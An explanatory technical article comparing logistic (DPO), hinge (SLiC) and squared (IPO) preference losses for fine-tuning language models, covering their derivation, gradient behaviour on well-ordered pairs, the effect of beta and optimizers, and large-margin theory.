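# How hard preference losses push responses that are already preferred: hinge, squared and logistic losses compared

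## What is a preference loss, and what does its margin measure?

A language model is a program that takes a prompt and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). It writes by drawing one token after another. Training on a very large body of text makes a model fluent, but fluent text is often not what a user wants, so developers train the model further. Much of this further training relies on comparisons, because people find it easier to pick the better of two summaries, for example, than to write an ideal one.

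Preference data consists of preference pairs, each a prompt with two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. In a minimal example from Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the manual page for an open-source training tool, the prompt is "The sky is", the chosen response is "blue." and the rejected one is "green." Real pairs are longer. *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) used 64,000 human judgments between short summaries of Reddit posts, a dataset that many later experiments also use. The labels can come from another AI model instead of a person.

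A preference loss is a formula that turns each pair of responses into a number. The number is high when the model's probabilities have moved the wrong way on that pair and lower when they have moved the right way. Training changes the model's parameters in small steps to reduce the average over all pairs. The three most common formulas are the logistic, hinge and squared losses. Under all three, the preferred response should gain, but their slopes differ once that gain is large.

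### Log-probabilities and the reference model

The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it. Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, so researchers take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. If a model gives "blue" a probability of 0.4 and the full stop after it 0.5, the response has probability 0.2, and its log-probability is −0.92 + (−0.69) = −1.61 (all logarithms here are natural). A log-probability of −50 is ordinary for a response of a few dozen tokens.

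Preference training usually starts from a model that has learned to imitate good example responses through supervised fine-tuning. Developers keep a frozen copy of this starting model, called the reference model. Papers write π (for "policy") for the model in training and π_ref for the reference model, so π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives to response y for a given prompt.

The standard measure of how far the two have drifted apart is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

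KL(π, π_ref) = the average of log(π(y) / π_ref(y)), over responses y drawn from π

The divergence is zero when the two models give every response the same probability, and positive otherwise. If there are only two responses, the reference model gives each 0.5, and training moves the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, then the divergence is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.37. The order of the arguments matters. Averaging over the reference model's responses instead, and inverting the ratio, gives 0.51.

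### From a reward model to a loss on pairs

The older way to train on preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fit a reward model, a separate network that gives each response a score r(y), to the preference pairs. They then use reinforcement learning to raise the language model's average score, less a penalty for leaving the reference model:

average r(y) − β · KL(π, π_ref)

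The coefficient β sets how strongly the penalty discourages drift from the reference model. The penalty is needed because a reward model is reliable only on text like its training data, and a language model that writes very different text can get high scores for poor responses. Overoptimization occurs when true quality falls while the training objective keeps improving. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) were the first to measure it systematically, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They found that the gold score first rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew.

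Fitting a reward model requires some assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

probability that y₁ beats y₂ = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

A score gap of 0 means an even chance, a gap of 1.1 means 75%, and a gap of 2.2 means 90%. The prediction depends only on the gap, so adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change it.

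The Bradley-Terry model also restricts which preferences can be represented. If annotators pick A over B 75% of the time, and B over C 75% of the time, the score gaps add, so the model requires them to pick A over C 90% of the time. Annotators who pick A over C only 75% of the time violate the model, even though their ranking isn't circular. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a bigger network does not remove this kind of error, because no assignment of a single score to each response can reproduce such preferences.

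RLHF works, but it requires training several networks and sampling from the language model throughout. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) derives a loss from the same objective in three steps, and this loss needs neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning.

It begins with the fact that the penalized objective has an exact solution. For any reward function, the best possible model is

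π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The optimal policy π_opt is the reference model π_ref reweighted by reward. The factor exp(r(y)/β) raises the probability of high-scoring responses, especially when β is small. Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over every possible response, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. No other policy does better, because the objective equals β log Z − β · KL(π, π_opt). Z does not depend on π, and the KL term reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π_opt.

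The next step turns the formula around. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β · log(π_opt(y) / π_ref(y)) + β · log Z

So a reward function determines its optimal model, and we can compute the reward from that model's probabilities, up to a constant for each prompt.

Unfortunately that constant contains Z, a sum over every text the model could write, which nobody can compute. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the gap between two scores, and both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so they share the same Z. It cancels in the subtraction:

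r(chosen) − r(rejected) = βΔ

Δ = log(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected))

The log-ratio margin Δ measures how much more the trained model has raised the log-probability of the chosen response than that of the rejected one, relative to the reference model. The loss depends on a pair only through the scaled margin u = βΔ. Under the Bradley-Terry model, σ(u) is the predicted probability that an annotator picks the chosen response. Maximizing the likelihood of the recorded choices therefore means minimizing −log σ(u) = log(1 + exp(−u)), which is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO). In *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, Lambert implements it in four lines of code: three subtractions of log-probabilities and one logistic function.

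### One family, three losses

This derivation depends on the logistic function only in its last step, the appeal to likelihood. The identity r(chosen) − r(rejected) = βΔ holds for any reward, so any sensible way of fitting a reward model to pairs has a direct counterpart. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) builds a family of losses on this observation. It treats reward fitting as binary classification, where the task is to score the right response higher. It then takes a convex function f from the classification literature and trains on the average of f(u). The paper also proves that the best model under f(u) is the same one that RLHF would reach with a reward model fitted by f.

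| Loss | Method | f(u) | Ancestor in classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | DPO | log(1 + exp(−u)) | logistic regression |
| Hinge | SLiC | max(0, 1 − u) | support vector machine |
| Squared | IPO | (u − 1)² | least squares |

SLiC stands for sequence likelihood calibration and IPO for identity preference optimization. Tang and colleagues require f to slope downwards at u = 0. Training normally begins with π equal to π_ref, so every pair has Δ = 0, and the downward slope ensures that the first step favours the chosen response.

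An invented pair shows what the quantities look like. Suppose the two responses have these log-probabilities before and after some training:

| | Reference model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −50 | −52 | −2 |
| Rejected | −42 | −49 | −7 |

The log-ratio margin is Δ = −2 − (−7) = 5. At β = 0.1, a common setting, u = 0.5. The logistic loss is log(1 + exp(−0.5)) ≈ 0.47, the hinge loss is 0.5 and the squared loss is 0.25. At the start of training, with u = 0, they were 0.69, 1 and 1. These values shouldn't be used to rank the losses, because any loss can be multiplied by a constant. Tang and colleagues, for example, divide the logistic loss by log 2 in their plot so that all three start at 1. How each loss changes with u is more informative.

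A margin of 5 means that the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one have risen by a factor of exp(5), or about 150. In this example, the chosen response has still become less probable, and the rejected one is still about 20 times as likely because the reference model favoured it so heavily. Wills and colleagues stress that a positive margin measures a change relative to the reference model, and doesn't guarantee that the chosen response is now the more likely of the two or that its probability has risen. Both responses often become less probable during preference training. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call a drop in the chosen response's probability "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment*.

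When researchers describe a pair as "already correctly ordered" during direct preference training, they usually mean Δ > 0. Hugging Face's tool follows this convention, logging the share of pairs with u above zero as "rewards/accuracies" and the average of u as "rewards/margins".

The coefficient β converts between the two margins. The hinge and squared losses both reach zero at u = 1, which corresponds to Δ = 10 at β = 0.1 and Δ = 20 at β = 0.05. A larger β therefore means a smaller change from the reference model is enough to reach that point, which is consistent with β's original role as the strength of the penalty for moving away from that model.

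### Two traps in the notation

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) introduced the squared loss in a different form. It directly maximizes the probability of being preferred, without the Bradley-Terry model, under a KL penalty with coefficient τ. Each pair enters the loss twice, once as recorded, with a target of 1/τ for Δ, and once in reverse, with a target of 0. The two squares combine into one centred on the midpoint, so the loss pulls Δ towards 1/(2τ). Setting β = 2τ recovers the version in the table, because (u − 1)² = 4τ² · (Δ − 1/(2τ))². The factor 4τ² changes the size of the gradient but not the location of the minimum.

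Reusing the letter β for τ can make reported IPO settings ambiguous. Lambert writes the target as 1/(2β), which gives Δ = 5 at β = 0.1, while the table's version gives Δ = 10 at the same nominal β. Two experiments described as "IPO with β = 0.1" may therefore have target margins that differ by a factor of two.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) rewrites the squared loss as a target for the trained model's own log-ratio, log(π(chosen) / π(rejected)), which should equal the reference model's log-ratio plus a constant. In the invented pair, the reference log-ratio is −8. With β = 0.2 in the table's version of the loss, the constant is 5, so the trained model's log-ratio of −3 meets the target exactly. The loss is then zero, even though the rejected response is still the likelier one. This happens whenever the reference model's log-ratio favours the rejected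 response by more than the constant.

The name "SLiC" hides a bigger ambiguity. The original loss of Zhao and colleagues is

max(0, δ − log π(chosen) + log π(rejected)) − λ · log π(y_target)

The loss uses no reference model. The hinge compares the raw log-probabilities with a fixed margin δ, which was 1 in the experiments. The second term is supervised and rewards the model for giving high probability to a good example response y_target. This term keeps the model near its starting point without a second copy of the network in memory.

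In *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) compared this raw hinge with a version that divides each probability by the reference model's, which they call "hinge-norm". They dropped the supervised term after finding that it brought no significant improvement. Hinge-norm is the hinge loss in the table and the "hinge" option in Hugging Face's tool.

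For the invented pair, the raw log-ratio is −3, so at a scale of 0.1 the raw hinge loss is 1 + 0.3 = 1.3, while the normalized hinge loss is 0.5. The raw hinge reaches zero only when the trained model makes the chosen response likelier than the rejected one by a set margin, however strongly the starting model favoured the rejected one. If the starting model already favours the chosen response by more than that margin, the raw hinge starts at zero and contributes no gradient, whereas the normalized hinge starts at 1 for every pair.

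Most comparisons of the three losses use the normalized hinge without the supervised term, including those by Tang and colleagues and by Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. Their results for "SLiC" are evidence about the hinge function on u, and only indirectly about the method Zhao and colleagues proposed.

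## How hard does each loss push a pair that is already in the right order?

Gradient descent, the basic training method, moves the parameters a small step against the gradient of the loss. A pair's influence on the model therefore depends on the slope of the loss at that pair's margin. For any loss f(u) in the family, the chain rule gives three factors:

gradient for one pair = f′(u) · β · ∇Δ, where ∇Δ = ∇log π(chosen) − ∇log π(rejected)

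The reference model affects u, but it is frozen, so it drops out of ∇Δ. This last factor is the same whichever loss we choose. On a given pair, all three losses move the model along the same line in parameter space, and they differ in how far they move it and, for the squared loss, in which direction. The slopes are:

- logistic: f′(u) = −1 / (1 + exp(u)) = −σ(−u)
- hinge: f′(u) = −1 below u = 1, and 0 above it
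- squared: f′(u) = 2(u − 1)

| Scaled margin u | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | −0.50 | −0.27 | −0.12 | −0.018 | −0.0025 |
| Hinge | −1 | corner | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Squared | −2 | 0 | +2 | +6 | +10 |

Training raises the margin where the slope is negative and lowers it where the slope is positive. The hinge has a corner at u = 1, where software normally sets the slope to 0. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the logistic push equals the probability that an annotator would pick the rejected response. At u = 2, both are 0.12.

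As with the loss values earlier, only changes within a row are meaningful. Suppose a batch contains one new pair at u = 0 and one well-ordered pair at u = 4. Under the hinge loss, the well-ordered pair contributes nothing. Under the logistic loss, it has about 1/28 of the new pair's weight. Under the squared loss, it has three times the new pair's weight, and the update pushes its margin back down.

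The zero in the hinge row is exact. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) computes influence scores, which estimate how much training on one pair would lower the loss on a validation set. Under the hinge loss, a training pair beyond the margin scores exactly zero. Validation pairs beyond the margin also contribute nothing to the score, so it estimates only the improvement on validation pairs still short of the margin.

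The same comparison arises outside language models, in classifiers that must rank positive examples above negative ones. *Pairwise AUC Optimization Needs Corrective Power* (2026) finds that the squared loss keeps pushing pairs that are already well separated. It favours the squared hinge, max(0, 1 − u)², which doesn't push easy pairs and pushes wrongly ordered pairs in proportion to the size of the error. The ordinary hinge and the logistic loss don't scale their push with the error in this way. At u = −4, their pushes are 1 and 0.98, while the squared hinge and the plain squared loss both push with strength 10.

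### One pair over time

To see where these slopes lead, follow a single pair under gradient descent with very small steps. Write η for the learning rate (the size of the steps) and g for the length of ∇Δ, and assume for now that g stays constant. The scaled margin then changes at the rate

du/dt = −k · f′(u), with k = ηβ²g²

One factor of β comes from the gradient and the other from converting Δ into u. Starting from u = 0, each loss has a simple solution.

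Under the hinge loss, the margin grows at a constant speed, u = kt, and stops at u = 1. Under the squared loss, it follows u = 1 − exp(−2kt), so it grows quickly at first and slows as it approaches 1. If something else has pushed the margin above 1, the squared loss pulls it back towards 1 at the same exponential rate, whereas the hinge loss leaves it unchanged.

For the logistic loss, the equation is du/dt = k / (1 + exp(u)). Multiplying both sides by 1 + exp(u) and integrating gives

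u + exp(u) = 1 + kt

Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, derives an equivalent formula for Δ. When u is large, exp(u) dominates the left side, so u is close to log(kt). Ten times as much training therefore adds about log 10, or 2.3, to the scaled margin.

| Training time kt | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Squared | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
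| Logistic | 0.44 | 2.18 | 4.57 | 6.90 |

The logistic margin starts slower and passes 1 only at kt = 2.7. Its later growth is modest in units of u but multiplies the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one by a large factor. At β = 0.1, the hinge loss stops after these odds have risen by a factor of exp(10), about 22,000, whereas a logistic margin of 4.57 corresponds to a factor of nearly 10²⁰.

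Real training differs from this picture in two ways. First, the gradient length g changes. In one of Kruzhilov's runs, a batch-level estimate of g rose from about 250 to 360 during the first pass through the data, which would roughly double k. Second, pairs share parameters, so an update for one pair also changes the margins of others. After the hinge loss stops pushing a pair, updates for other pairs can still raise its margin further above 1, or lower it below 1, where the hinge loss pushes it again. Large-margin theory covers the case where many pairs can all be ordered correctly at once.

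### Two kinds of tail

Tang and colleagues sort losses by their tail, meaning their slope at large margins. The first class contains the logistic loss, the exponential loss exp(−u) and the Savage loss 1/(1 + exp(u))², whose slopes shrink but always stay negative. The second contains the hinge, the squared loss and the squared hinge, whose slopes reach zero or turn positive at a finite margin. They argue that losses in the second class hold the model closer to the reference model at a given β, because they don't keep increasing the margin of any single pair.

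Tang and colleagues illustrate this with a toy problem from Azar and colleagues. There are three possible responses, and the reference model gives each a probability of 1/3. The data always rank y₁ above y₂, y₂ above y₃ and y₁ above y₃. With β = 1, the three losses of the first class drive the model towards answering y₁ every time, while the others stop short of that. The hinge loss stops with y₁ at 67%. The squared loss cannot set all three margins to 1, because the margin between y₁ and y₃ is the sum of the other two. Its minimum is at 2/3 for each of the two smaller margins and 4/3 for their sum, which puts y₁ at 56%. Perfectly consistent preferences are an extreme case, however, and Tang and colleagues expect the logistic loss to behave reasonably on real data, where annotators sometimes disagree.

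Near the start of training, the tails have no effect yet. For small u, a smooth loss is close to its second-order expansion:

f(u) ≈ f(0) + f′(0) · u + ½ f″(0) · u²

Because f′(0) is negative, the linear term decreases as the margin grows, while the quadratic term penalizes any departure from the reference model. Completing the square turns the expression into a squared loss, apart from constants, with β replaced by β · |f″(0)/f′(0)|. So all smooth losses initially resemble the squared loss, and the ratio |f″(0)/f′(0)| gives the relative strength of their regularization towards the reference model.

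For the logistic loss, f′(0) = −1/2 and f″(0) = 1/4, so the ratio f″(0)/|f′(0)| is 1/2. The ratio is 1 for both the squared loss, with derivatives −2 and 2, and the exponential loss, with −1 and 1. The approximation therefore predicts that a logistic loss with β = 0.1 acts like a squared loss with β = 0.05 and settles at Δ = 20, or u = 2. In the slope table, however, the logistic loss still pushes upwards at u = 2 with about a quarter of its initial strength. The approximation fails even more clearly for the hinge loss, which is a straight line around u = 0. Its ratio is 0, which would mean no regularization, but it stops pushing completely at u = 1.

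The exponential and squared losses both have a ratio of 1, so they would behave alike if only the expansion mattered. Their tails are very different, though. Under the exponential loss, the margin of a single pair follows u = log(1 + kt), which grows without limit, much like the logistic margin. Comparing the exponential and squared losses therefore tests whether the tail matters in practice.

Tang and colleagues trained summarization models with six losses over a wide range of β and recorded the median KL divergence from the reference model during training. At large β, the squared loss and the squared hinge kept the model closest to the reference, the exponential, logistic and Savage losses let it move furthest, and the hinge fell in between. The losses' tails predicted this grouping better than their expansions did. At small β, the losses hardly differed.

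That dependence on β makes sense because u is β times the log-ratio margin. At β = 10, a pair reaches u = 1 at a log-ratio margin of only 0.1, so most of training takes place in the tail. At β = 0.01 it needs a margin of 100, which many pairs may never reach. Tang and colleagues offer another explanation that could also apply: the quadratic penalty on the training pairs tracks the KL divergence well only while the model stays close to the reference.

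### When the push becomes too weak to matter

The logistic push never reaches zero, but at some point it becomes too small to have a noticeable effect. Kruzhilov models this with a stopping tolerance τ. The push on Δ is β · σ(−βΔ), and the model treats a pair as finished once this falls below τ. The tolerance stands for several things together: the noise from sampling random batches, the decline of the learning rate over a run, and the limited length of training. Setting the push equal to τ and solving for the margin gives

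Δ* = (1/β) · log(β/τ − 1)

At the start of training, the push on Δ is β/2. If β is below 2τ, this push is already under the tolerance and the pair never moves, which Kruzhilov calls the dead zone. Above 2τ, a larger β strengthens the initial push but also makes u grow faster with Δ, so the push fades sooner. The stopping margin is largest near β = 4.6τ, where it is about 0.28/τ.

With τ = 0.0006 and β = 0.1, a pair stops at Δ* = 51, or u = 5.1, about five times as far as the hinge loss would take it. At β = 0.01, it stops at Δ* = 275, or u = 2.8. At β = 0.001, it stays at zero, because the dead zone extends up to β = 0.0012. Δ* is largest near β = 0.0028, where it reaches 464. Since u is only 1.3 there, the logistic loss in effect stops only slightly further out than the hinge loss.

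This contradicts the usual understanding that a smaller β always lets the model move further from the reference. To test this, Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, on 36,299 preference pairs from HelpSteer3, a dataset of human judgments. All runs used the logistic loss and plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with the same learning rate, and only β varied. The table compares the formula at τ = 0.0006 with averages over 1,920 held-out pairs.

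| β | Predicted Δ* | Measured mean Δ | Mean u | KL per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0 | 16 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 28 | 0.03 | 0.35 |
| 0.0025 | 461 | 152 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 275 | 75 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| 0.075 | 64 | 22 | 1.6 | 0.07 |
| 0.3 | 21 | 12 | 3.7 | 0.01 |

The margin and the KL divergence both clearly rise and then fall. Their heights don't match the formula, and Kruzhilov doesn't expect them to, since the formula describes the ceiling for one pair and the measurements average over pairs with very unequal margins. The location of the peak gives τ = 0.00060, and fitting the shape of the whole curve gives 0.00064. Their agreement shows that the model is consistent with the data, but it doesn't confirm an independent prediction, because both values come from this same sweep.

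The sweep is weaker evidence for saturation. At β = 0.0025, a pair at the mean held-out margin has u = 0.38 and retains about four fifths of its initial push, which is still above the tolerance, so training probably ended there because the schedule ran out. The single-pair formula u + exp(u) = 1 + kt also produces a peak without a tolerance if training time is fixed. Because k contains β², Δ grows in proportion to β when β is small and falls roughly as log(β)/β when β is large. Whether training stops at a tolerance or at the end of the schedule, lowering β far enough with SGD and a fixed learning rate leaves the model close to where it started.

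Most developers, however, use adaptive optimizers such as Adam or AdamW. These divide each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, so a constant factor such as β cancels. β stops cancelling only when gradients are so small that the tiny constant added for stability dominates the denominator. Kruzhilov estimates that at the start of training this happened around β = 0.00001 in one setup and around 0.0000007 in another, far below the usual range of 0.01 to 0.2. Within the usual range, the dead zone largely disappears and a smaller β does allow larger margins.

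Adam also cancels other factors that all gradients share, including a slow general decline in σ(−u). As the logistic push fades across the dataset, Adam enlarges the steps to compensate. The rule that ten times more training adds 2.3 to the margin holds for plain gradient descent, and under Adam the margin can grow faster. Adam can't compensate in this way for the hinge loss once every pair is past its margin, because rescaling a gradient of zero still gives zero. So Adam, which most developers use, probably widens the difference between how hard the logistic and hinge losses push pairs that are already in the right order.

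Results from ordinary practice fit this account better than they fit the dead zone. *GAW-PO* (2026), which proposes a way to weight individual tokens, reports that DPO is commonly run with β near 0.1. In its own sweep, standard DPO did best around 0.02 and got much worse below that. The paper attributes the decline to destructive updates, whereas a model in the dead zone would fail to move.

The loss curve is a poor guide to any of this because it reflects u, not Δ. Kruzhilov trained two models on another dataset, UltraFeedback, one with β = 0.01 and the other with β = 0.02 and half the learning rate. After the first pass through the data, their validation losses differed by at most 0.005, but the model with the smaller β had moved about three times as far from the reference in KL divergence. It also had a lower length-adjusted win rate, 49% against 62%, when another language model judged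 the responses.

The squared loss also has a scaling problem. In the form (Δ − 1/(2τ))², where τ is now the penalty coefficient of Azar and colleagues, the initial push on Δ is 1/τ, so lowering τ makes it stronger. At τ = 0.01 the push is 100, but in the equivalent form (u − 1)², with β = 0.02, it is only 0.04. Under SGD the two forms would need learning rates that differ by a factor of 2,500, while Adam would compensate for most of the difference.

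### Ahead of the reference model, or more probable outright?

So far "already preferred" has meant Δ > 0, but it can also mean that the chosen response is more probable than the rejected one. In the invented pair from the previous section, log(π(chosen)/π(rejected)) rose from −8 to −3, so the chosen response has become more probable relative to the rejected one but is still the less probable of the two.

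Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, call the set of models in this position the "undesirable solution space". Such a model has improved on the reference and lowered its DPO loss, yet still favours the response that people rejected. To leave this region, a pair needs a margin Δ larger than the reference model's initial bias. The table shows what that takes at β = 0.1, using the single-pair equations:

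| Reference log-ratio | Final log-ratio, hinge or squared | Logistic push at a log-ratio of 0 | Training time kt to get there, logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | +2 | 0.31 | 2 |
| −20 | −10 | 0.12 | 8 |
| −80 | −70 | 0.0003 | about 3,000 |

The hinge and squared losses always add 10 to the log-ratio here, which is enough for the first pair but too little for the other two. The logistic loss never quite stops pushing, which is an advantage for pairs that the reference model gets badly wrong. It would eventually correct all three pairs, though the last would take impractically long.

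Training begins at Δ = 0, where the logistic slope is 0.5 whatever the reference model prefers, and the push weakens only as Δ increases. Yang and colleagues write that the gradient is small whenever the reference model strongly favours the rejected response, which isn't true at the start of training. Their description of the weakening push as a trap is fair for strongly biased pairs.

Their central theorem is that DPO and RLHF pursue the same objective only if, for every pair,

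reference log-ratio > −(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) / β

where r is the true reward. The condition says that the best model under RLHF must itself favour the chosen response outright. With a reward gap of 1.1, which corresponds to annotators agreeing 75% of the time, and β = 0.1, it fails for any pair whose reference log-ratio is −11 or lower. The condition correctly identifies the pairs that RLHF would leave in the wrong order. It is harder to accept as a requirement for equivalence, because the derivation of DPO uses only the difference between two log-ratios and never the sign of either. If labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, the ideal DPO solution has the same Δ as the RLHF solution on these pairs too, and both models favour the rejected response. The objectives diverge when every recorded preference counts as certain, since the logistic loss then rewards an ever larger margin.

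Yang and colleagues also note that the logistic loss divided by β approaches the hinge max(0, −Δ) as β grows. This hinge stops pushing once the trained model's log-ratio passes the reference model's, which is −8 for the invented pair. With a very large β, the logistic loss therefore stops pushing after almost any improvement over the reference. To fix this, they propose adding an offset inside the loss, a kind of target margin.

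The distinction affects how to read reported accuracies. When Wills and colleagues base accuracy on the sign of Δ, they give an unchanged pair half credit, so a model scores exactly 50% before preference training, however well the reference model ranks the responses. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) counted outright order instead, and found that most leading preference-tuned models ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly on common datasets. It attributes much of the shortfall to DPO's difficulty in reversing even mild ranking errors in the reference model.

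## What does large-margin theory predict when every training pair can be ordered correctly?

The single-pair equations describe how far each loss drives one margin. In a real dataset, thousands of pairs share one set of parameters, and a large model may be able to order them all correctly with many different parameter settings. These settings can order new pairs differently, so it matters which one a loss leads to. Large-margin theory predicts this for linear classifiers, and much of the intuition about hinge and logistic losses in preference training comes from it.

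### Separable data and the support vector machine

Consider a linear model of preferences. Each response has a list of numerical features, and its score is their weighted sum. The margin of a pair is then u = w · x, where w holds the weights and x is the chosen response's features minus the rejected one's. (To keep the notation light, x absorbs the coefficient β.)

A set of pairs is separable if some weight vector w makes every margin positive. Two pairs with feature differences (1, 0) and (−1, 0) aren't separable, because one margin is always the negative of the other. More features make separation easier, and Rosset, Zhu and Hastie, in *Margin Maximizing Loss Functions*, call separability a mild assumption when there are very many features. A language model has billions of parameters, so the assumption is plausible for preference data unless the same pair appears with both labels.

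If one w separates the data, infinitely many others do as well. Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, choose the one with the largest margin. Multiplying w by ten multiplies every margin by ten without changing a single decision, so a fair comparison divides the smallest margin by the length of w. This ratio is the normalized margin. Maximizing it is equivalent to finding the shortest weights that give every pair a margin of at least 1:

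minimize ‖w‖² subject to w · xᵢ ≥ 1 for every pair i

This is the hard-margin support vector machine (SVM). Its solution is a sum of the xᵢ with nonnegative coefficients, and only pairs with a margin of exactly 1 can have a positive coefficient. These pairs are the support vectors, and deleting all the others would leave the solution unchanged. Cortes and Vapnik cite a bound showing that the expected error rate on new examples is at most the expected number of support vectors divided by the number of training examples. This bound doesn't depend on the number of features, so a classifier with a billion features can still generalize well if it has few support vectors.

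When the data aren't separable, the soft-margin SVM lets pairs fall short of 1. Each pair's shortfall is max(0, 1 − u), which is the hinge loss, and the SVM minimizes the sum of these shortfalls plus a penalty on ‖w‖². Preference training usually uses the hinge loss without that penalty.

### A worked example with two pairs

Suppose a hard pair has x = (1, 0) and an easy pair has x = (3, 1). The hard pair's responses differ only in feature 1, while the easy pair's chosen response has more of both features. The only evidence about feature 2 therefore comes from the easy pair, and it is slight but favourable.

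The hard pair requires a first weight of at least 1, so no solution can be shorter than (1, 0). These weights give the easy pair a margin of 3, so (1, 0) is the maximum-margin solution and the hard pair is its only support vector. The table compares this solution with the results of small gradient steps from zero under each loss. Time is the step size times the number of steps.

| Method | Weights | Hard pair's margin | Easy pair's margin |
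|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin (SVM) | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 |
| Squared loss, final | (1, −2) | 1 | 1 |
| Hinge loss, final | (1, 0.08) | 1 | 3.08 |
| Logistic loss, at time 1,000 | (6.9, 0.24) | 6.9 | 21 |

The squared loss reaches zero only if both margins equal 1. The hard pair fixes the first weight at 1, which alone would give the easy pair a margin of 3, so the second weight must be −2 to reduce that margin to 1. The model then penalizes feature 2, although the data, if anything, favoured it. If a new pair's chosen response has more of feature 2 and is otherwise identical to the rejected one, x = (0, 1), its margin would be −2 and the model would order the pair incorrectly.

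Under the hinge loss, both pairs contribute to the updates at first, so the weights move along (1, 0) + (3, 1) = (4, 1). The easy pair's margin reaches 1 when the weights are (4/13, 1/13). After that, only the hard pair contributes, and the weights move along (1, 0) until they reach (1, 1/13).

That is close to the maximum-margin solution, but the hinge loss doesn't guarantee it. Gradient descent stops as soon as every margin has reached 1, whatever the weights are. If training began at (1, 5), the margins would be 1 and 8, the loss would already be zero, and the weights would never move. Their normalized margin is about 0.2, compared with 1 for the best solution. Adding a penalty λ‖w‖², with any positive λ up to 1/2, makes the minimum exactly the maximum-margin solution, (1, 0), wherever training starts.

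Tang and colleagues write that the hinge loss finds the separator with the largest margin on separable data. This is true of the SVM, but their own preference losses include no norm penalty. Developers often use weight decay, but ordinary weight decay doesn't supply the missing penalty. It shrinks a model's parameters towards zero, while w in preference training corresponds to the change from the reference model.

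Under the logistic loss, the hard pair's push fades roughly as exp(−w₁) and the easy pair's as exp(−3w₁ − w₂), which is much faster, so the hard pair soon supplies nearly all of the gradient. The first weight keeps growing with the logarithm of time, as in the single-pair case, while the second levels off at about 0.24. The direction of the weights therefore turns slowly towards (1, 0). It is 5.7° away at time 10, 3° at time 100, 2° at time 1,000 and 1° at time one million. The hinge loss stops at 4.4°, so the logistic loss gives a better direction only if training continues well past the point where training with the hinge loss stops.

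### Which losses maximize the margin in general?

Rosset and colleagues prove a general version of this for training with a norm penalty. Suppose the data are separable and the loss f never increases with the margin. Minimize the total loss plus λ‖w‖², then let λ shrink to zero. The direction of the solution approaches the maximum-margin one if, for some T (possibly infinite) and every ε > 0,

f(t(1 − ε)) / f(t) → ∞ as t rises to T

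In other words, reducing the margin by any fixed fraction must eventually multiply the loss by an arbitrarily large factor. To see why this is enough, take two separators of length 1 with smallest margins m₁ > m₂, and multiply both by a large number t. With n pairs, the total loss of the better separator is at most n · f(t·m₁). The worse one has a loss of at least f(t·m₂) from its weakest pair alone. Once f(t·m₂) is more than n times f(t·m₁), the separator with the larger margin has the lower total loss.

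The logistic loss meets the condition with T infinite, because its tail is close to exp(−t). The hinge and squared hinge meet it with T = 1, where they reach zero. A loss with a 1/t tail does not meet it, because the ratio never exceeds 1/(1 − ε). The theorem does not cover the squared loss, because that loss rises again when t exceeds 1.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, show that the logistic loss doesn't even need the penalty. They assume a linear model, separable data, a small fixed step size and a smooth, decreasing loss with an exponential tail. From any starting point, gradient descent then gives

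w(t) = ŵ · log t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is the SVM solution, t is the number of steps, and the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets. The weights grow without limit, but their direction converges to that of ŵ. Nothing in the loss asks for a large normalized margin, so researchers call this an implicit bias of the training algorithm.

The training loss falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps, but the error in the direction falls only as 1/log t, so halving that error requires squaring the number of steps. In *Characterizing the implicit bias via a primal-dual analysis*, Ji and Telgarsky (2019) prove that for the exponential loss the rate also depends on the number of pairs, n, as log n / log t. They also prove that no constant step size can improve this rate. Leaving constants aside, 10,000 pairs would need 10⁸ steps to bring this ratio down to 0.5, and 10⁴⁰ steps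 to reach 0.1. With a suitable schedule of increasingly aggressive steps, they get a rate of 1/t.

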